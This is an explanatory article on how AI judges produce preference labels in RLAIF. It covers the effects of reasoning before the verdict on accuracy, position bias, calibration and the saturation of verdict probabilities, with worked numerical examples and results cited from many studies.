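# Chain-of-thought reasoning before the verdict in AI preference labeling

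## How does an AI judge produce a preference label, with and without reasoning?

Preference labeling, a stage of language-model training, means recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People did this work first, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called a judge, compares the responses instead.

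A judge can name the better response immediately, or it can first write out its reasoning, which is called chain of thought. The reasoning text is the rationale, and the final choice, usually a single token such as "A" or "B", is the verdict. Instead of the verdict itself, training often uses the verdict probability, which is the probability the judge gave to "A" against "B" when answering. This probability can show whether the comparison was close, though after a rationale it is usually near 0 or 1.

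### From two responses to a trained assistant

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, built the first RLAIF system at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so they had a judge (their term is "feedback model") apply a short list of written principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, later broke the method into five steps:

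1. Collect prompts. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behavior. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest.
2. Have a model write two responses to each prompt.
3. Show the judge the prompt and both responses, and turn its answer into a label.
4. Train a reward model on the labels. This is a language model that reads one response at a time and gives it a numerical score, and training pushes the score of the better response above the score of the other.
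5. Train the assistant, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The judge works only in step 3, where it labels a fixed set of pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses that the judge never saw. Any flaw in the labels therefore affects the assistant indirectly, through what the reward model learns from them.

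Much of the appeal of AI labeling is its low cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that labeling one pair of summaries with GPT-4, including the rationale, cost about $0.06 at the prices of the time, compared with $0.67 for a human annotator.

### The direct method

Bai and colleagues gave their judge a multiple-choice question. The prompt holds the conversation so far, then a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 (one begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"), then the two responses as options (A) and (B). It ends with the unfinished line "The answer is:". A few solved examples in the same format come before the question. The judge was a pretrained model, which only continues text, and the natural way to continue that last line is with an option letter.

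Nobody has to let the judge write the letter. At every position a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software can read off the two that matter. These come as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives "A" a log-probability of −0.40 and "B" one of −1.25. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.670 and 0.287, which leaves about 0.04 for every other token. To drop that remainder, one divides by the sum of the two:

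P(A) = 0.670 / (0.670 + 0.287) = 0.70

This operation, exponentiating and then normalizing, is the softmax. With two options, the result depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities, which is the log-odds of A over B. Here the gap is 0.85, and the sigmoid function gives the same answer, 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) = 0.70. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

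The result, 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, is a soft label. Rounding it to 1 and 0 makes a hard label, which records only the winner, not the margin. Lee and colleagues, whose judge chose between the tokens "1" and "2", preferred soft labels because they carry more information.

The margin enters the reward model through its training loss. Write p for the label and q for the probability that the reward model implies for A, which is the sigmoid of the difference between its two scores. The loss is the cross-entropy:

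loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest when q equals p, so a label of 0.70 trains the reward model to score A above B by 0.85, the same gap as the judge's.

### Reasoning first

In the reasoning method, the judge writes an explanation before its preference is measured. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls to the judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their direct prompt for comparing summaries ends in "Preferred Summary=". For the first call, they replaced that ending with a request to explain which summary is better, followed by "Rationale:". The judge then wrote its rationale, always choosing the most likely next token, up to a limit of 512 tokens. The average rationale was 61 tokens long. For the second call, they joined the original prompt, the rationale and the old ending "Preferred Summary=" into one text, and computed the softmax over "1" and "2" as before.

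One of their examples concerns a post by someone who worries about losing a long-distance girlfriend. The judge's rationale starts with the verdict that Summary 2 is better, then criticizes Summary 1, partly for saying that the girlfriend has graduated from college, which Summary 1 doesn't say. The judge sees the whole rationale, including this error, when the second call asks for a number.

The direct method uses the probability P(A | x), where x is the question with its two responses. The reasoning method uses P(A | x, r), where r is the single rationale the judge wrote. A different rationale for the same pair could give a different probability.

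To get reasoned labels, Bai and colleagues recast the multiple-choice question as a dialogue, with the question and both options in the user's turn, and began the assistant's turn with "Let's think step-by-step:" for the judge to continue. They also replaced the pretrained judge with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, because that model typically wrote better rationales. Their direct and reasoned labels therefore come from different models as well as different prompts, so any difference between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Lee and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the same model, so their comparison is cleaner.

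### Position bias and the order swap

Judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested for this by showing the judge each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often it picked the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs, the next largest for 21%, and the smallest for 56%. All three wrote a rationale before choosing, so reasoning did not eliminate the bias.

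Newer models still show position bias. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. The verdict failed to reverse in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Those rates include random variation and inconsistent ties as well as position bias. On hard pairs, even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent verdicts nearly a quarter of the time.

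The direction of the bias also varies between judges, so a single fixed correction would not work for all of them. When the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position after the responses were swapped, it chose the first 94% of the time, while the two smaller models heavily favored the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-biased judgments by Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of summaries, of which 794 favored the second position in both orders and one favored the first.

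The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.80 when a response is in slot A. After the swap, the same response is in slot B, so its score is now the probability of "B", say 0.60. The label is the mean, 0.70.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can produce a different label than averaging the verdicts. If a response gets a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the verdicts cancel into a tie, but the mean of 0.65 still favors it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote a rationale and could also declare a tie. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of response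 pairs with known winners. Combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders still leaves a distortion. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model position bias as a fixed amount b that is added to the log-odds in one order and subtracted in the other. If the true log-odds are 0.85, a probability of 0.70, and the bias is a strong 1.5, the two orders give log-odds of 2.35 and −0.65. These convert to probabilities of 0.91 and 0.34, whose mean of 0.63 favors the right response by too small a margin. Averaging the log-odds before converting them would recover 0.70 exactly, provided the bias is a constant shift.

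Averaging over both response orders can also produce a label near 0.50 when the judge is confident in each call. If it gives a response 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, the mean is 0.50. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) computes the entropy of the order-averaged probability, which is highest at 0.50, and has the judge abstain when the entropy is too high. In RLAIF, a soft label of 0.50 can therefore come from near-even probabilities in both orders or from a strong preference that reversed with the order, and the label alone doesn't show which.

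### Calibration, and why accuracy misses it

A soft label is worth keeping only if its probability is meaningful. The standard test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident at that level.

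For preferences, "correct" normally means agreement with human annotators, who disagree among themselves. Lee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73–77% for their summarization data. A label of 0.70 may therefore reflect the judge's doubt about which response is better, or a real split in human opinion. When several people had voted on the same pair, Wang and colleagues used the average vote as the target.

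Expected calibration error summarizes calibration in one number. After verdicts are grouped into bins by stated confidence, it is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and the share of its verdicts that are correct, weighted by bin size. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 0.90 confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 at 0.60, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

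A judge's probabilities can differ widely from actual win rates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) groups 490 comparisons into bins by the probability that response A is better, computed from the judge's token probabilities. In the top bin, that probability averaged 0.98, but A won 61% of the time. In the bottom bin, it averaged 0.03, but A won 31% of the time.

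Expected calibration error can give a perfect score to a useless judge. If the better response is in slot A half the time, a judge that always answers 0.50 has an error of zero. The error also depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that A is better and the outcome, which is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. A judge that states 0.70 for A scores 0.09 if A is better and 0.49 if B is. A judge that states 1.00 scores 0 if A is better and 1, the worst possible score, if B is.

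*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) scores judges with the Brier score and with log loss, the same cross-entropy that trains the reward model. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a judge gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and grows without limit as the probability the judge gave the true outcome nears 0, so the evaluation first clips every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999.

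Accuracy behaves quite differently. It checks which side of 0.50 the probability falls on and nothing else. Imagine 100 pairs in which A is better 70 times, and three judges that can't tell the pairs apart and so give every one of them the same probability:

| Stated P(A) | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
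| 0.99 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The three have the same accuracy, but 0.70 ranks first and 0.99 last in every other column. Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy rewards naming a winner whenever the true probability is above 50%, whereas squared error rewards getting the probability itself right. Lee and colleagues mainly measure a judge by its agreement with human preferences, which is a form of accuracy. They convert a label of [0.6, 0.4] to [1, 0] before comparing it with the human choice, so a prompt that moved every verdict from 0.51 to 0.99 would not change the measured agreement.

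## Does reasoning first make the judge choose the better response more often?

Usually it does, but the gain depends heavily on the task. When one response contains an error the judge can find by working through the problem, as in mathematics or code, reasoning first often adds roughly 10 to 20 points of accuracy. On helpfulness, safety and legal quality, the gain is usually under 4 points and sometimes negative. These figures describe general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, not reward models trained to reason before scoring.

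### Small gains on human preferences

The earliest evidence comes from the constitutional AI work. Bai and colleagues gave their judges 438 conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and asked which reply was more helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers had written the conversations and decided the right answers. Models already got well over 90% of an older set of 221 right, so the team added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, the right answer is a harmless reply that engages with the request rather than an evasive one.

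Reasoning improved accuracy significantly for the larger models, and averaging over five rationales added a little more. Bai and colleagues expected from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels. However, a test of 438 questions can detect only fairly large effects. At 80% accuracy, its standard error (the typical gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions) is 1.9 percentage points.

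Lee and colleagues ran a larger test, with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, and treated human annotators' choices as correct. Each cell below gives PaLM 2's agreement with the annotators, first without a rationale and then with one. The short prompt essentially asks which response is better, while the detailed prompt resembles the instructions human annotators receive.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
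|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 → 77.5% | 67.8 → 69.1% | 69.4 → 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4 → 78.0% | 67.6 → 67.8% | 70.1 → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one solved example | 76.2 → 77.4% | 67.6 → 67.4% | 71.5 → 69.9% |
| Detailed, two solved examples | 76.3 → 76.8% | 67.3 → 67.4% | 71.6 → 69.2% |

With about 3,500 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n). The judge labeled the same pairs with both prompts, so some of this noise cancels when the two figures in a cell are compared. With separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 1 point, and no single gain with the short prompt would be clearly distinguishable from noise. The amount of noise that cancels depends on how many verdicts changed between right and wrong when the judge reasoned first. If 10% changed, the gain of 1.4 points on summaries would be 2.6 standard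 errors, and if 20% changed, it would be 1.9.

The short-prompt results therefore support a real gain of about one point, mainly because agreement rose by a similar amount on all three tasks. The gains of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 points with the detailed prompt could easily be noise. With two solved examples, the rationale lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points, the largest change in the table. The best harmlessness result in the experiment, 72.1%, came from the short prompt with two solved examples and no rationale.

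Part of the gain on summaries may come from the criteria named in the request for a rationale, which were coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, rather than from reasoning. The detailed prompt without a rationale reached 77.4% agreement, almost the same as the short prompt with one. The choice of model mattered far more than either change to the prompt, with agreement on summaries rising from 62.7% with the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge to 78.0% with the largest.

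### Thinking judges on RewardBench

Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can turn it on or off to compare the same model with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy with thinking off and then on. "Chat Hard" contains pairs that differ in subtle ways, "Reasoning" contains mathematics and code, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the four categories.

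| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 47.8 → 48.1% | 51.5 → 70.3% | 51.9 → 62.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0% | 46.6 → 60.1% | 71.6 → 71.7% | 65.8 → 86.9% | 67.6 → 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1% | 60.1 → 78.8% | 84.2 → 87.7% | 77.1 → 96.1% | 79.1 → 89.7% |

The mean score rises by about 10 points at every model size, but some of the gains come from different categories. Scores on mathematics and code rise by 19 to 21 points for all the models. The smallest model also gains 19 points on ordinary chat, where the largest has almost no room to improve. On Chat Hard, the gains increase with model size, from 2 to 14 to 19 points. The smallest model stays below 50% on both Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing, so a judge needs a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it with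 difficult comparisons.

Thinking first barely changes Safety accuracy for the two smaller models and raises it by 3.5 points for the largest. Jayarao and colleagues got much better results from the two larger models by giving them a rubric that defined, among other things, a proper refusal. With the rubric and no thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% on Safety and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5%, nearly 13 points more than it scored with thinking. The rubric did not help the smallest model.

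Reasoning also turns some right verdicts into wrong ones. For the 4-billion model, Jayarao and colleagues counted the pairs that only one mode judged correctly:

| Category | Only thinking correct | Only non-thinking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Chat Hard | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Reasoning | 16.6% | 1.7% |

In mathematics and code, reasoning first corrected nearly ten verdicts for every one it made wrong. The ratio was a little over two to one in Safety and about one and a half to one in ordinary chat.

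Much of the improvement in mathematics and code came from weaker position bias. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. In a sample that Jayarao and colleagues used to test for bias, the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on Reasoning pairs stayed the same after a swap 76% of the time with thinking off and 96% with it on. At those rates, reversals would lower accuracy by about 12 points without thinking and 2 points with it. That 10-point difference is roughly half of the 19-point gain. Some of the reversals are probably random rather than caused by position, since the judge sampled its answers.

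The pattern also holds outside English. On a sample of a 23-language version of RewardBench, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 20 points on Reasoning, 11 on Chat Hard and 4 on Safety, and left Chat unchanged.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking used 1.8 times as much computation on average. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt used about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. The increase from thinking is larger when measured in tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that the 4-billion-parameter model used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking on, depending on the dataset.

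A judge may still reason before its verdict when its thinking mode is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking disabled, still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the models they tested, this happened less with multiple-choice questions and least with yes-or-no questions. If a non-thinking judge writes even a short rationale first, comparing it with a thinking judge understates the difference between reasoning and answering at once. Reading the token probabilities directly after the prompt avoids this problem.

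### Stronger models and other kinds of task

Stronger models show the same split between tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on three benchmarks. In JudgeBench the better response is the correct one, and in LLMBar it is the one that follows the instructions. RewardBench 2 mixes several kinds of task, and the judge picks the best of four responses. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments.

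| Judge | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | LLMBar | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RewardBench 2 | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | LegalRewardBench | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LegalRewardBench | 82.3% | 83.0% |
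| Qwen3-4B | LegalRewardBench | 73.1% | 74.9% |

GPT-5.6's gain of 8.7 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs is far outside the sampling error, unlike its gain of 1.8 points on LLMBar's 419 pairs. But Qwen3.5-4B gained 17.4 points on LLMBar, so reasoning can help a weak judge with following instructions. Subramanian ran that model's reasoning mode in only one response order, which makes its figures less certain. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, where larger models already gave better immediate verdicts, leaving less room for reasoning to improve them.

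This is consistent with the results from the smallest Qwen3 model. A judge can be too weak to reason usefully about a hard comparison, or strong enough to get it right without reasoning. Reasoning helps most between these extremes, and where that range lies depends on how hard the task is.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges' consistency, which they measured without human labels. When they stopped judges from explaining their verdicts, the verdicts generally became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models became much less consistent, but some of the strongest were as consistent as before or slightly more so.

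Reasoning added little to legal judging, even though the material is difficult. Four of the five models Huang and colleagues tested improved, but none by as much as 2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.9. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about 0.9. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves legal judging, but gains this small are weak evidence of a general benefit.

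Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning first improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding on all three of their benchmarks. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little or fell. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and made no difference when the better response was obvious. It reduced accuracy when the judge broadened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

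### What reasoning gives the judge

In tasks with a correct answer, reasoning seems to help mainly by letting the judge work out that answer and compare the responses against it. If so, a judge that is given the answer should have less need to reason, and Subramanian's experiments support this. He tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for a multiple-choice question in a single pass and write no text. On JudgeBench their accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. He then had GPT-5.6, with reasoning, write one short reference answer for each question, and asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 now scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning.

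Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave small judges the correct answer and asked whether a single response was right or wrong. On mathematics, 8 of 13 judges did better with an immediate verdict of at most 10 tokens than when they could reason first. With the answer in the prompt, the judge only has to check whether two results match, and a long rationale mostly adds chances to go wrong. On general tasks, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. The biggest difference was on WinoGrande, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6%. WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to, so recognizing a correct answer takes some inference even when the judge has been given it.

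A reference answer also helped much more than thinking in the legal test. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% overall, and from 87.5% to 96.1% on tasks such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case. This is probably because reasoning helps a judge find errors it already has the knowledge to detect, and a judge can't derive a statute it doesn't remember the way it can derive the answer to an algebra problem.

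The format of the question matters too. In most of these tests the judge had to choose one of two responses, but *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 4 31B could also declare a tie. Every pair had a correct winner, so a tie always counted as a mistake. Thinking raised the judge's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.1%, but when it picked a winner, its accuracy rose only from 87.3% to 87.6%. Those figures imply that it picked a winner about 86% of the time without thinking and 91% with it, so nearly all of the gain came from declaring fewer ties. The experiment used only 32 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it shows that a judge can score higher just by picking a winner more often.

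### What accuracy comparisons leave out

Most of these comparisons, like Lee and colleagues' agreement rate, measure only which response the judge chose, so they can't show whether a rationale pushed the probabilities toward 0 or 1. Jayarao and colleagues read the verdict from the judge's text, and Zhang and colleagues define a judgment as either 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi did use the full distribution of possible verdicts, and they found that reasoning often made their judges worse.

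A small gain in accuracy can therefore come with a larger loss in label quality. In Lee and colleagues' results for summaries with the short prompt, agreement was 76.1% without a rationale and 77.5% with one. As a hypothetical, suppose the direct judge always gives its choice a probability of 0.761, which is perfectly calibrated, and the reasoning judge always gives its choice 0.99. Accuracy improves by 1.4 points, but the Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.22 and the log loss from 0.55 to 1.04.

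At that level of confidence, the reasoning judge would need to agree with the annotators on 81.4% of pairs to match the direct judge's Brier score, and on about 88% to match its log loss. Gains like those in mathematics and code would be large enough, but the gains on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness would be too small.

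## Why does the final probability end up near 0 or 1?

The simplest explanation is that the rationale usually states which option is better before the model gives its verdict. If the text already ends with "so (A) is less harmful", the next option letter is almost certain to be A, however close the comparison was. Bai and colleagues noticed that their judge's rationales typically named the better option, which left its probabilities close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. This shift toward 0 or 1 is called saturation.

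*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports an extreme case from fact-checking. Xu examined the token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as it compared claims with evidence. The judge filled in a reasoning field and then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge chose "supported" or "refuted" although the correct label was "conflicting", which was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token only records a decision the judge has already made in its reasoning. An option can therefore have a tiny probability even if the judge considered it earlier.

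### One run and the average over runs

Each rationale r that the judge could write for a pair has some probability P(r | x) of appearing and leads to its own verdict probability. The judge's overall preference is the average:

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(A | x, r), summed over all possible rationales r

*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same average for a judge that checks mathematical solutions for errors. A single run gives only one of the values P(A | x, r) in that average.

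Suppose 7 out of 10 rationales favor A and lead to a probability of 0.99 for A, while the other 3 favor B and lead to 0.01. A's average probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. But each run gives either 0.99 or 0.01, as it would for an easy pair.

In this formula, x includes the instruction to reason first, so the average doesn't have to equal the direct method's probability. If reasoning improves the judge's choices, the two should differ.

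### Where the doubt goes

Write q for the probability from one run, P(A | x, r), and p for its average over all runs. If a verdict counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so it can serve as a measure of doubt. It splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

E is the average over rationales. To derive the formula, expand each part:

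- E[q(1 − q)] = E[q] − E[q²] = p − E[q²]
- Var(q) = E[q²] − p²

In the sum, E[q²] cancels, which leaves p − p², or p(1 − p).

E[q(1 − q)] is the average uncertainty left within a run after the judge has written its rationale, and Var(q) is the disagreement between runs. In the example, the first is 0.010 and the second is 0.202, or 95% of the total of 0.212. If every rationale had instead left the probability of A at 0.696, the total would be the same, but all of it would be within runs and visible in a single run. Saturation can therefore leave the total uncertainty unchanged while moving it from within runs to between them.

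Ye and colleagues measured a similar split, using entropy instead of variance. They had Qwen2-Math-72B generate 10 rationales for each of 1,152 solution steps, each with a verdict on whether the step contained an error. Disagreement between rationales predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as total uncertainty did, and better than the uncertainty within each run.

In the same experiment, uncertainty within a single run still predicted mistakes better than chance, and averaging the verdict probabilities worked better than counting the verdicts. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) instead counted verdicts across runs for judges that compare two responses. They ignored the probabilities because they found the verdict distribution very sharply peaked after the reasoning.

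### What greedy decoding hides

Lee and colleagues' judge used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. Running the judge again on the same pair therefore normally produces the same rationale. With random sampling, a second run could contradict the first, revealing disagreement that greedy decoding hides.

The greedy rationale may not favor the option that most rationales favor. Suppose a judge starts by discussing accuracy 40% of the time, coverage 30% of the time and style 30% of the time, and only the rationales that start with accuracy favor B. If each run gives A a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, as before, the average is 0.60. But greedy decoding always starts with accuracy, so it gives A a probability of 0.01.

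When a rationale opens with its verdict, as in Lee and colleagues' example about the girlfriend, the judge's uncertainty disappears even sooner. If the judge is 60% likely to begin by naming Summary 2, greedy decoding always names Summary 2, and the rest of the rationale is conditioned on that choice.

Wang and colleagues, who also used greedy rationales, call this loss of spread "sharpening". They attribute it to the judge following only one of many possible lines of reasoning.

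### Has the judge found real evidence?

The final probability may be near 0 or 1 because the rationale names the answer. The judge may also have found real evidence, such as an arithmetic mistake in one response, which would justify more confidence. Or instruction tuning or reinforcement learning may have made the judge overconfident before it wrote anything. All three can happen at once.

A labeler's accuracy limits how confident its labels should be. High confidence can be justified in mathematics and code, but on summaries PaLM 2 still disagreed with human annotators on more than a fifth of pairs after reasoning. Near-certain labels for summaries would therefore be far too confident as predictions of human choices.

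If the judge has found decisive evidence, most of its rationales should reach the same verdict, and p itself should be close to 0 or 1. When ten rationales split 7 to 3, at least three of the near-certain verdicts must be wrong. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a bias shared by all the rationales would also produce it.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra confidence models show after reasoning is justified. Seven models answered more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, both directly and after reasoning. Reasoning made every model more confident, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

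Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy could not have changed. Expected calibration error still rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, so some of the added confidence was unjustified. Across all questions, however, the error fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because they also answered more questions correctly with reasoning.

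For some judges, the verdict probability is misleading. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters tended to give higher probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones. Confidence based on evidence should be higher for right verdicts.

### Taking the answer out of the reasoning

If the stated answer causes the near-certainty, removing it should make the model less certain. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They took about 3,900 questions where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, masked every exact mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

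The table shows how well the answer's probability separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |

Masking the answer reversed most of the damage, which is strong evidence that the stated answer was a major cause. Welch and colleagues also found that confidence rose as the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

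However, the ranking score doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved away from 1. The result was also less clear on visual mathematics problems, where masking random tokens substantially worsened the ranking. In preference labeling, masking the answer might help less, because a rationale with every mention of "Summary 2" masked could still contain praise for one summary and criticism of the other, making the verdict easy to guess.

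Deleting only the concluding sentence would probably have even less effect. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes tests in which a model answered questions with a rationale in its prompt. Removing the sentences that stated the answer changed the model's accuracy little or not at all, and removing more and more of the ending lowered it gradually. The tests measured accuracy rather than confidence, but they suggest that clues to the answer are spread throughout the rationale.

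Confidence can also rise when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, it described all four as symptoms, but it still chose the right one, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly.

### When the probability jumps

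Researchers can also track the probability during the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science problems.

The probability usually jumped instead of rising steadily. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came well before the end of the reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13–23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often went on to express doubt or recheck their work, but their confidence stayed high. A rationale that sounds hesitant near the end can therefore still lead to a confident verdict.

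Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often gave high probability to other answers, 0.69 on average, and later abandoned them. This looks like real deliberation, so at least part of the final confidence probably comes from working on the problem. But Scalena and colleagues kept only cases where reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in the correct answer, which makes large jumps more likely. The jump also doesn't show whether confidence rose because the model found the answer or because it stated it, since the sentence that completes a calculation usually does both.

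A model may also lean toward an answer before its reasoning names it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of nine models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer. The estimate matched what the text had revealed so far on only 61.9% of reasoning steps. But they counted a model as settled once the estimated probability passed 0.3, so a model could lean toward an answer early and still become nearly certain only when the text states it.

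### The effect of training

Training could make a judge overconfident even without a rationale. Pretraining uses log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards good responses instead, and keeping a realistic probability on the model's second choice doesn't increase the reward.

This could explain part of the saturation in constitutional AI. The direct labels, which were reasonably well calibrated, came from a pretrained model. The judge that reasoned first had been trained with RLHF and might have been overconfident even without a rationale.

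Training can't be the whole explanation, because saturation also appears when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with and without a rationale, and the spread of possible verdicts was always narrower with the rationale. Fu and colleagues also compared each model with itself.

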